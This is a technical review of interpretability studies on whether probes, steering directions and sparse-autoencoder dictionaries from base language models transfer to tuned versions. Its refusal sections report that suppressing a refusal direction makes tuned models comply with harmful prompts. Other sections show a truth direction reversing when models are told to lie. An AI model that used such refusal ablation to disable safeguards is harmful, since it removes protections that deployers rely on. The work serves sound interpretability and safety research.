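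To test the circuit in each model, the researchers fixed every attention head outside the circuit at its average activation and left the feed-forward networks alone. Faithfulness is the model's accuracy with those heads fixed, divided by the accuracy of the full model.

| Model | Full model | Circuit from LLaMA-7B | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
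| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position scored 0.01 or less, which shows that the task needs particular heads, but not that tuning could easily have moved the task to other heads. Vicuna is the only one of the three models tuned for conversation, and it was hardly better at the task than LLaMA-7B. Its score of 0.97 shows that instruction tuning left a working circuit in place, but with almost no improvement in performance, it is little evidence of how such tuning improves a model.

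The two arithmetic models did improve. In them, the base model's circuit alone outperformed the full base model, so the same heads had become better at the task. But when Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit from scratch in each model, they found 175 heads, including roughly all the original ones and others that testing only the base model's circuit would have missed.

They also determined what information the heads carry by changing one property of the prompt at a time and checking which heads passed the change on. In all four models, the circuit tracks the position of the right box in the list, not its label or contents. Patching activations from the tuned models' circuits into LLaMA-7B improved its performance, so backward transfer can succeed, although it often failed for Du and colleagues. The two experiments differ in the models, the task and the kind of activation patched,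 so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

### The truth direction

For truth, Du and colleagues computed a difference of means on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. They measured steering with

$$\frac{\tilde P-P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the average of $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$ over false statements, and $\tilde P$ is the same average after adding the direction. A value of 1 means that the model labels all the false statements "TRUE" with complete confidence. A mirrored formula covers steering from true to false. The table shows probe accuracy in percent and the steering effect for Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's instruct version.

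| Test set | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on instruct | Base probe on instruct | Instruct model steered with own direction | Instruct model steered with base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
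| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Science facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Forward transfer from the base model was very strong. Its probe was at most 2.3 points worse than the instruct model's own, and on Spanish words it was 3.8 points better. The steering effects differed by at most 0.04. The differences were even smaller for the SFT model. For Mistral's instruct model, the base probe ranged from 0.2 points worse to 4.7 points better.

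The results for cities show something else as well. The same base probe classified 81% of statements correctly in the base model and 96% in the instruct model. The direction still worked, but the instruct model's activations separated true from false statements more cleanly along it. A high cosine between the two directions wouldn't have revealed this improvement. (It is less visible in Mistral, where the figure for cities rose only from 93.8% to 95.8%.)

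How strongly the steering results support a claim about truth depends on which prompts the direction came from. The main text describes prompts with four worked examples, but according to the appendix, the direction came from plain statements without examples. At the end of a prompt with examples, the model is about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", so a difference of means taken there could simply be a direction for the next word. If the appendix is right, the direction carried over from plain statements to the labelling task, which is better evidence that it concerns truth. In either case, the steering test only covers a choice between two labels, so it doesn't show that the base direction would make a tuned model more truthful in an ordinary answer.

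Instructions can also change the truth direction. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed this direction in three instruct models, once with a prompt asking for honest answers and once with a prompt asking for lies. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, started to diverge at about layer 9, and were almost opposite by the later layers. The same happened, though less clearly, when a model had a reason to lie but wasn't told to, such as when it played a salesman. Yang and colleagues traced the change in answers to a few attention heads in the middle layers. Patching these heads' activations from the lying run into the honest one changed the answer and rotated the direction.

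They measured the turn by the largest drop in cosine from a layer in the first half of the network to one in the second half. Across prompts, the drop averaged 1.45 out of a possible 2 for lying. It averaged 1.16 when the model was instructed to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, but shuffling the true and false labels in that case produced a drop at least as large 63% of the time. The result for lying is therefore much more reliable than the one for agreeing with users.

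Du and colleagues took their Llama direction from layer 12 and steered layers 8 to 12, before most of this turn happens. A base model's truth probe that works at layer 12 on honest prompts could give reversed readings at layer 25 when the tuned model is lying. The tuned model's own direction, found on honest prompts, would fail in the same way, so the reversal wouldn't necessarily mean that tuning had broken the probe. Researchers can tell whether it had only by comparing the probe with the tuned model's own version on the same prompts and at the same layer.

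### Refusal

The result for refusal was very different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model as the difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then measured how often the tuned models refused when this direction was added on harmless prompts, which should make refusals more common, and when it was suppressed on harmful prompts, which should make refusals less common.

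| Tuned model | Prompts | No intervention | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT (Tülu 3) | Harmless | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmless | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | Harmless | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | Harmless | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT (Tülu 3) | Harmful | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
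| Gemma-2-9B instruct | Harmful | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | Harmful | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's refusal direction had 8% of the effect of the instruct model's own direction on harmless prompts and 3% on harmful ones. For Gemma, the shares were about 10% and 11%. For Qwen, by far the smallest model in the table, they were 37% and 89%, so the base direction worked nearly as well as the instruct model's own on harmful prompts. Du and colleagues still conclude that the refusal direction has limited forward transfer, including in Qwen.

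They describe backward transfer as effective, relying on earlier work that also found that base models refuse some harmful requests before any tuning. Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of the harmful prompts. Some of these refusals could be imitations of older assistants, whose conversations may appear in recent pre-training data. If so, the amount of transfer would depend on how many such conversations a base model's pre-training data included, as well as on how its developers tuned it.

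### What the SFT model adds

The base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% for the base model and 8% for Meta's instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model more inclined to refuse, and that the DPO stage in Meta's training later reduced this inclination.

These data can't show that preference training caused the gap between 0.85 and 0.08, because the two tuned models come from different lineages and their different instruction data could also have caused it. Testing the same base direction on the DPO version of Tülu 3, which was trained from this SFT model, would isolate the effect of preference training.

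The SFT model's other results suggest that it responds differently to steering, regardless of which model the direction comes from. Suppressing the SFT model's own direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts only from 0.99 to 0.79, while suppressing the same direction in the instruct model lowered the rate from 0.98 to 0.36. On harmless prompts, the SFT direction made the instruct model refuse 98% of the time. The direction was therefore effective, but the SFT model was easier to push towards refusing than away from it. This fits the first half of Du and colleagues' explanation. Because the SFT model was easy to push towards refusing, and the base direction had no effect on it on harmful prompts, the 0.85 is weak evidence that the base and SFT models represent refusal in the same way.

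### Why a base direction can look worse than it is

Du and colleagues found a very low cosine similarity between the refusal direction in the Llama base model and those in its tuned versions. Tsatsos measured turns of 17° to 35° for harmful and harmless requests, which correspond to much higher cosines of 0.82 to 0.96. The input format probably explains part of the gap. Tsatsos gave every model the same raw text, whereas Du and colleagues used a simple user-and-assistant layout for the base model and the official chat templates for the tuned ones. Du and colleagues also chose the token at which to read the direction separately for each model. The three Llama directions came from three different positions, so the low cosine partly reflects differences between tokens.

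A base direction can also be a noisy estimate. Suppose an investigator splits the prompts into two halves and computes the direction from each, giving $a$ and $a'$ for the base model and $b$ and $b'$ for the tuned one. If the errors are independent and roughly at right angles to everything else, they lengthen the vectors without adding to the dot products. The cosine between the true directions is then approximately

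$$\frac{\cos(a,b')}{\sqrt{\cos(a,a')\,\cos(b,b')}}.$$

If the measured cosine between the base and tuned directions is 0.15, the corrected value is about 0.29 when the two base estimates have a cosine of 0.3 with each other and the two tuned estimates have a cosine of 0.9. If the two base estimates have a cosine of 0.95 instead, the correction barely changes the result, and noise can't explain the low cosine between the models.

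This only corrects for random error. The difference of means between harmful and harmless requests contains everything that differs between the two groups, including their topics. In a tuned model that refuses 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, much of this difference may reflect refusal. In a base model that refuses 21% of the harmful requests, more of it may reflect the harmful content. Splitting the prompts won't help, because both halves would contain the same mixture. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. One could test this explanation by computing the base model's direction from harmful prompts alone, as the difference of means between those it refused and those it didn't.

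Refusal may not be a single direction even in the tuned model, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. If so, a direction from the base model could match one component of refusal and miss another, and a single cosine similarity would average over both.

The length of each refusal direction also matters, because Du and colleagues added the directions without rescaling them. If the base model separates the two groups of requests less widely than the tuned model does, its direction is shorter and shifts the activations less. The base direction was evidently long enough to affect the SFT model, but the instruct model may need a larger shift. Rescaling both directions to the same length would show whether it does.

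Finally, a reply counted as a refusal if it began with a listed phrase, such as "I can't", "I am sorry" or "I don't". A harmless answer can begin with "I don't", and a base model can decline in words that aren't on the list. Miscounts are therefore more likely for base models than for assistants with a standard way of declining. Each rate also comes from only 100 prompts, which gives a rate near 0.2 a standard error of 0.04. The drop from 0.21 to 0.17 when Du and colleagues suppressed the base model's own direction could be chance, but the difference between 0.08 and 1.00 is too large to be chance.

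### Directions for character traits

OLMo 3 has checkpoints from every stage of training, which the refusal comparison lacks. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) from checkpoints throughout the 7-billion-parameter model's pre-training. They used these directions to steer the final base model and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

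Chat models can take on a trait when instructed to in a system prompt, but base models aren't trained to follow such instructions. The researchers therefore had the base model continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who had the trait in one set and its opposite in the other. They kept only the continuations that another model judged to be coherent and to show the intended trait. The direction, called a persona vector, is the difference between the mean activations over the two sets of continuations. The judge model also scored the steered models' answers for the trait, from 0 to 100.

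Directions from the base model still steered the fully post-trained model in its own chat format, even though the text changed from stories about Alex to conversations with a user. The plots show that the base directions change the tuned model's score and by how much, but not what share $R$ of the tuned model's own effect they reproduce.

Steering had moderate effects on average. In a test of different ways to elicit the evil trait from a base model, it raised the score from about 1.6 to 14. The standard deviation across answers was larger than this increase, so steering probably changed some answers a lot and others hardly at all.

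A low cosine between refusal directions isn't enough to predict that steering will fail. The earliest usable directions, from the first 0.22% of pre-training, steered the post-trained model even though their cosine with directions from the end of pre-training was only about 0.3. That is far above chance, but it means that only 30% of the push goes along the later direction. The rest may have its own effect, or the tuned model may need only a small push.

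The comparison across stages partly supports what Du and colleagues suggest about DPO. The same base directions had less effect after DPO than after SFT, and reinforcement learning reduced the effect only slightly further. For the evil trait, the effect was larger in the SFT model than in the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this increase reflects easier extraction from instruction-tuned models, but that can't explain it here because all the directions came from base checkpoints. The increase looks more like a real change in how the SFT model responds, similar to the Tülu 3 model's strong response to the base refusal direction. Results from two models and different traits are too limited to establish a general pattern, but they are a good reason to test each stage separately.

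The researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, where directions from the base model also generally transferred to the instruct model. The exception was the evil trait, for which only directions from late base checkpoints were useful. Those from before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the instruct model.

### The assistant's own direction

Preference training and instruction tuning teach a model to play an assistant, so we might not expect a base model to have a direction for "being the assistant". In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) defined such a direction by asking instruct models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the mean activation over the roles from the mean activation when the model answered as itself.

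To look for the same structure before tuning, they gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B role-playing answers written by the instruct version, and found the main axes along which its activations varied between roles. These axes were nearly identical to the instruct version's. Because both models were reading the same text, the result shows that the base model distinguishes a ghost's answer from a consultant's in much the same way, but not that it would use those axes when writing its own text.

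In a steering experiment, Lu and colleagues took the assistant axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions, which then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening and steering strength. As they steered further towards the assistant, the speakers in the completions more often had supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and described themselves as friendly or helpful. They mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose less often. The speakers also became less outgoing in Gemma and less open to new experiences in Llama.

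Steering with the direction therefore affected the base models, but it made them describe a helpful human rather than an AI assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly comes from human characters in the pre-training data and that post-training linked it to being an AI. If they are right, the base and tuned models share a direction, but it stands for a somewhat different concept in each. A steering test that scored only helpfulness would have missed this difference, which appeared because the base models could describe the speaker in their own words.

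## Reusing a feature dictionary trained on the base model

A feature dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained without labels to express each of the language model's activations as a sum of a few features.

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of compute, and many public ones come from base models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained theirs mainly on the base versions of Gemma 2 and added some for one instruction-tuned version as a comparison. Researchers therefore often apply a base model's dictionary to a tuned model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, using pre-training documents, and then used it to analyse how post-trained versions process chat conversations.

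### Training an SAE

The investigator picks a layer, runs the language model on a large amount of text and collects the activations. For an activation $x$, the type of SAE that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) use in *Feature Drift* computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives one number per feature, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, while the language model stays fixed.

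Galichin and colleagues use 65,536 features and allow 100 to be active per token. With so few active at once, the SAE does best if each feature captures a pattern that recurs in the text, such as Python code. Other SAEs have no fixed $k$. Their training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the feature values, so the number of active features varies from token to token.

### Judging it on another model

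The most direct measure is the share of variance that the reconstruction misses,

$$\text{unexplained variance}=\frac{\mathbb E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always answering with the mean scores 1. Papers differ in the denominator. *DLM-Scope* (2026) divides by $\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^2$, without subtracting the mean. If the mean accounts for 90% of the average squared length, an unexplained variance of 30% on the first definition becomes 3% on the second.

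The number of active features per token, called L0, can also reveal a poor fit. In an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty, L0 often rises when the features don't suit the activations. In a TopK SAE, L0 is fixed at $k$, so it can't be used to detect a poor fit.

Neither measure shows whether the reconstruction kept what the language model needs. To test that, the investigator replaces $x$ with $\hat x$, lets the model finish its computation and measures the next-token loss. Many papers convert the result into a share of loss "recovered",

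$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation.

This percentage is too flattering. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, measured a clean loss of 1.70 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and a loss of 10.37 with the activation removed. Suppose a dictionary gives a loss of 2.00. It has then recovered

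$$\frac{10.37-2.00}{10.37-1.70}=96.5\%.$$

But the loss has risen by 0.30, so the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by 26%. This increase in loss is larger than the 0.19 difference between the base and instruct models on the same text.

The percentage is high because the baseline, the model with the activation removed, predicts so poorly. It does no better than giving every token in Mistral's 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability, which produces a loss of 10.37, the natural logarithm of 32,000. Almost any reconstruction recovers most of that loss. The rise in loss over the intact model is more informative, especially when compared with the rise that the tuned model's own dictionary causes.

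### Where base dictionaries transferred

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model for each of three pairs, at a middle layer, and tried each SAE on both models. All the text came from the Pile, a general pre-training collection, and they left out tokens with extreme activations. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| Dictionary | Model | Active features | Unexplained variance | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
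|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 31.9% | 0.12 | 98.7% |
| Base | Instruct | 126 | 39.1% | 0.10 | 98.9% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 101 | 30.8% | 0.08 | 99.0% |
| Instruct | Base | 72 | 47.4% | 0.28 | 96.8% |

The base dictionary raised the instruct model's loss only slightly more than the instruct model's own dictionary did, but it activated 25 more features per token and still left more variance unexplained. Transfer in the other direction was clearly worse. The instruct dictionary raised the base model's loss by 0.28, close to the hypothetical case above, though the recovered share of 96.8% makes the transfer look successful. This may be partly because the dictionary activated only 72 features per token on the base model.

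For Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base dictionary left 41% of the variance in the chat model's activations unexplained, against 24% for the chat model's own dictionary, but it raised the loss less (0.24 against 0.43). The SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the whole activation, including parts that later layers may not use.

A small rise in loss can therefore mean that the model tolerates errors well. *Llama Scope* (2024) warns of this. Its dictionary for one middle layer of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised the loss by 0.162 in that model and by 0.090 in the instruct version, but the paper doesn't conclude that the dictionary fits the instruct model better.

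The base model's dictionary transferred poorly on Gemma v1 2B, where the base and chat models' weights differ widely. Using it raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, compared with 12.45 when the activation was removed.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, found the same contrast in models tuned for particular subjects. A base dictionary raised the loss of a mathematics version of Mistral-7B by 0.16, compared with 0.15 for the base model. It raised the loss of a Python version of Gemma v1 2B by 4.21, compared with 0.51 for the base model. The Python version was trained from the chat model, so its result reflects both the gap between the base and chat models and the effect of the Python training.

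### Extreme tokens and chat text

Kissane and colleagues left out about 0.2% of the tokens in both Mistral models. When they put these tokens back, the base dictionary's mean squared error on the instruct model jumped from 1,327 to 724,350. The loss rose by only 0.14 instead of 0.10, so the reconstruction error greatly overstates the harm to the model's predictions.

A little extra training solved most of this problem. The researchers continued training the base dictionary on the instruct model's activations for 5 million tokens of the Pile, whereas training a new dictionary had taken 800 million. With the extreme tokens included, the fine-tuned dictionary left 34.6% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by 0.11, compared with 30.6% and 0.08 for the new one. The fine-tuned dictionary used fewer features per token (86 compared with 101). The researchers didn't check whether its features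 were as easy to interpret.

They also tested the dictionaries on answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote to about 50 instructions. The model's loss on its own answers rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the instruct dictionary and to 0.49 with the base one. This means the typical probability of the next token fell from 85% to 63% and 61%, respectively. The recovered share was again above 97%.

The base dictionary did nearly as well as the instruct one, but neither performed well. Both were trained on the Pile, so a dictionary trained on conversations might do better.

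### New text or a new model?

Galichin and colleagues trained base dictionaries on 2 billion tokens of web text for six models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. To separate the effect of the text from that of the model, they tested each dictionary on the base model with web text, the base model with chat text, and the chat model with chat text.

Switching to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Much of the apparent effect of tuning may therefore come from the text. Overall, the degradation was between 5% and 10% for most models, and dictionaries trained on the chat models were about 9% better. The Qwen models showed almost no degradation, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pre-training data.

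They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, an increase of eight points would raise that to 28%, but a relative increase of 8% would raise it only to 21.6%. The comparison with the chat dictionaries may also unfairly favor the base ones, because the chat dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as much text.

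The base dictionaries worked about equally well at all three depths tested, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each model. This may not hold in the last few layers. *DLM-Scope* compared base and tuned dictionaries in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On the tuned model, the two dictionaries did almost equally well at five layers, the deepest being layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary raised the loss much more than the tuned one, especially on the tuned model's own answers. This is consistent with Wolfram and Schein's finding that the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B differ most in later layers when processing instructions.

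### Old features on new inputs

A base dictionary could transfer just because tuning hardly changed the activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation. Running both models on the same web text, they found that the two activations had a cosine below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, they compared the dictionary's error with the distance between the models,

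$$\text{ER}=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-\text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},$$

with both quantities averaged over tokens. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary described the chat model's activations better than the base model's activations did.

Galichin and colleagues also divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. This overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share 18 to 67 of them. The researchers conclude that tuning mainly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift.

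The first ratio is less impressive than it looks because selecting tokens with a cosine below 0.9 guarantees a large denominator. If both activations have the same length, the denominator is at least 20% of their squared length, so any reconstruction with an error below 20% of that squared length scores below 1. The result does show that the dictionary still works on the tokens that changed most.

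It is harder to tell whether tuning also created new features, because a base dictionary can describe a change only in terms of base features. If tuning added a direction that carries 1% of the variance and the dictionary missed it completely, the unexplained variance would rise by only about one percentage point, well within the degradation that the study found. The dictionary could therefore reconstruct the tuned model's activations well and still miss a few important new concepts.

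The refusal experiment provides more direct evidence for drift. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. They then combined the features in each list to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The features selected in the chat model reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, and those selected in the base model reached 0.34. Sixty-four random directions would reach at most about 0.17.

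Galichin and colleagues tested the effect of removing and adding each combination in the chat model. Removing the combination selected in the chat model made it refuse far less often, much as removing the full refusal direction did. Adding that combination made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. The combination selected in the base model had a weaker effect when removed and almost none when added. Directions already in the base dictionary can therefore control refusal in the chat model, though most of the directions that do so weren't the ones that best distinguished harmful requests in the base model.

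Two differences complicate the comparison. The chat model's prompts used a template and the base model's didn't, so some of the 59 replaced features may reflect the format. The combination selected in the base model was also about a third shorter, because the best fit to a direction shrinks as the match gets worse. Galichin and colleagues don't mention rescaling it.

A cosine of 0.51 also leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The study doesn't describe what the selected features respond to in the base model, so it isn't clear whether tuning changed what they represent or only how the model uses them.

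### Similar activations, different features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found a large gap between two measures of change. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on one task at a time and calculated the cosine between each token's activations before and after. Chopra then used the same frozen dictionary to convert both activations into feature values $z$, and calculated the cosine between those.

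| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The model Chopra calls a base model is the instruct version of Gemma 3 1B, and the dictionaries were made for that version. The study therefore shows the effect of a second round of supervised training on a narrow task, using 2,000 examples (50 for calling tools). It doesn't measure the change from a base model to an assistant.

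Chopra interprets the gap as semantic change hidden behind stable activations. The mathematics of an SAE makes such a gap possible even when the model has changed little. For vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a change of 28%. Activations also often share a large constant part, which raises the cosine and which the encoder largely subtracts. If this part makes up 90% of the squared length and stays the same, the whole difference falls on the remaining 10%. The cosine of that remainder is then

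$$1-\frac{2(1-0.96)}{2\times0.10}=0.6.$$

The dictionary can magnify the difference further. In this type of SAE, a feature is active only when its value exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 5, a drop from 5.2 to 4.9 switches the feature off. Large dictionaries can also contain features with nearly the same direction. If a token's only active feature is replaced by another whose direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the first, the reconstruction hardly changes, but the cosine between the two sets of feature values is 0.

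Both papers can be right, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately both before and after tuning while using different features each time. Galichin and colleagues did indeed find little overlap between the features active before and after tuning. Neither paper reports how much the active features would change under a random shift of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the difference reflects a change in concepts. An investigator can run this control without further training, by adding random vectors to the original activations until the cosine similarity between the shifted and original activations matches the value measured for tuning.

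Features don't always change this much. The course project compared Mistral-7B with its mathematics version at an early layer, where the average activation cosine was 0.965. Across 1,000 features, the correlation between a feature's values in the two models over many tokens averaged 0.96. Between Gemma v1 2B and its Python version, the average was 0.39, although about a tenth of the features still had a correlation above 0.8. This test is worth running on each feature before reusing its label for a tuned model.

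*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion, but with a less suitable test. Prasanth K tuned Gemma-2-9B on instructions with LoRA, subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's, and passed the difference through a dictionary trained on the base model. The reconstruction error was 1.1 to 2.5 times the length of the difference, so returning zero would have been more accurate. But the dictionary had learned to reconstruct whole activations, and it adds their constant part to every output. It would be fairer to encode the two activations separately and subtract their feature values.

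Prasanth K also trained new dictionaries on the differences. The new features had an average cosine of about 0.071 with their closest base features. The paper gives the value expected by chance as about 0, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067. The new features were therefore hardly closer to the base features than random vectors would be, which may be because training left most of them near their random starting values.

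### Reusing, fine-tuning or retraining

Before deciding whether to reuse the base dictionary, an investigator should run it on both the base and instruction-tuned models at the layer of interest, using web text and chat text. Kissane and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for most of their tests, so this takes little compute.

Reusing the dictionary makes sense if the unexplained variance, the number of active features and the rise in loss on the tuned model are all close to their values on the base model. Each important feature still needs to be checked against the texts that most activate it in the tuned model, because its meaning can change even when the average scores are good.

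Fine-tuning the dictionary makes sense when it mostly works but has a specific weakness. This may show up as a large error on a few extreme tokens, or as a moderate rise in unexplained variance and active features while the loss stays close to what a dictionary trained on the tuned model would give. If the weakness appears mainly on chat text, the extra training should include conversations. A dictionary from a model of another size can also be a useful starting point. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) converted dictionaries from smaller models for use in larger ones and found that starting from them could cut training compute by 50%.

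The dictionary needs retraining when its reconstruction is worse than predicting the mean activation, or when the model's loss using the reconstruction approaches its loss with the activation removed. Another sign is a large change in which features are ever active. In the course project, 48% of the Gemma dictionary's features were never active in the base model, compared with only 0.1% in the Python version.

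How a new dictionary is trained on conversations also matters. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye et al., 2025) argues that the usual practice of joining unrelated texts into blocks works poorly for instruct models. Its method, which avoids this, lowered the log-scaled reconstruction error from 5.20 to 0.65.

Testing whether tuning created a concept that the base model lacked also requires a dictionary trained on the tuned model, no matter how well the base dictionary scores. But the two dictionaries are hard to compare, because feature 500 in one does not correspond to feature 500 in the other, and they can divide the same concept differently. Training a single dictionary on both models at once gives both models a common list of features.

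## Looking for concepts that appear only after tuning

A dictionary trained on the base model can make a new concept look like an old one. If tuning gave a model a new direction for "this question needs up-to-date information", part of it would end up in the reconstruction error. The rest would activate old features that point partly the same way, so old features would seem to be active at new times. Chopra's comparison has the same limit, because it used only dictionaries from before the fine-tuning.

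A dictionary trained on the tuned model may well contain the new feature, but nothing in it distinguishes that feature from the thousands that both models share.

### One dictionary for both models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary, a crosscoder, on both models at once. The investigator runs the same text through both models and collects a pair of activations at every token. The crosscoder turns each pair into one list of feature values,

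$$f_j=\text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{tuned}}\cdot h^{\text{tuned}}+b_j\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs each model's activation from the same values, using a separate set of decoder vectors for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}+b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

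Feature 500 therefore means the same thing in both models, in that it is active on the same tokens, but its decoder vector can differ in direction and length. If the base model has nothing that corresponds to the feature, the best decoder vector for the base model is zero.

The original version minimises

$$\sum_m\lVert h^m-\hat h^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\sum_m\lVert d_j^m\rVert,$$

averaged over tokens, where $m$ runs over the two models. The second term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most feature values at zero. It includes the lengths of the decoder vectors because the crosscoder could otherwise escape the penalty by shrinking every $f_j$ and lengthening the vectors to match.

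To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

This relative decoder norm is 0 for a feature that only the base model uses, 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, and 1 for a feature that only the tuned model uses. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classes features as base-only up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and tuned-only from 0.9. A tuned-only feature can therefore have a base decoder vector up to a fifth as long as the tuned one.

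### How the penalty produces false tuned-only features

With the L1 penalty, the scores form three clear peaks, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Minder and colleagues argue that the penalty produces much of this pattern.

Take a feature that is active with a value of 1 and already points the right way, so that only the length $x$ of its decoder vector remains to be fitted. If the concept has strength $c$ in a model and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length, training minimises

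$$(c-x)^2+0.5x.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $x=c-0.25$, and a length can't be negative, so the solution is $x=\max(0,\,c-0.25)$. A concept of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 0.75 and 0. The feature has a score of 1, as if the base model lacked the concept. A base strength of 0.4 gives a length of 0.15, which is only a fifth of 0.75, so this feature also counts as tuned-only. The distortion is greatest for weak concepts. With strengths of 0.5 and 0.25, the base model has the concept at half the chat model's strength, but the lengths are 0.25 and 0. Minder and colleagues call this reduction to 0 "complete shrinkage".

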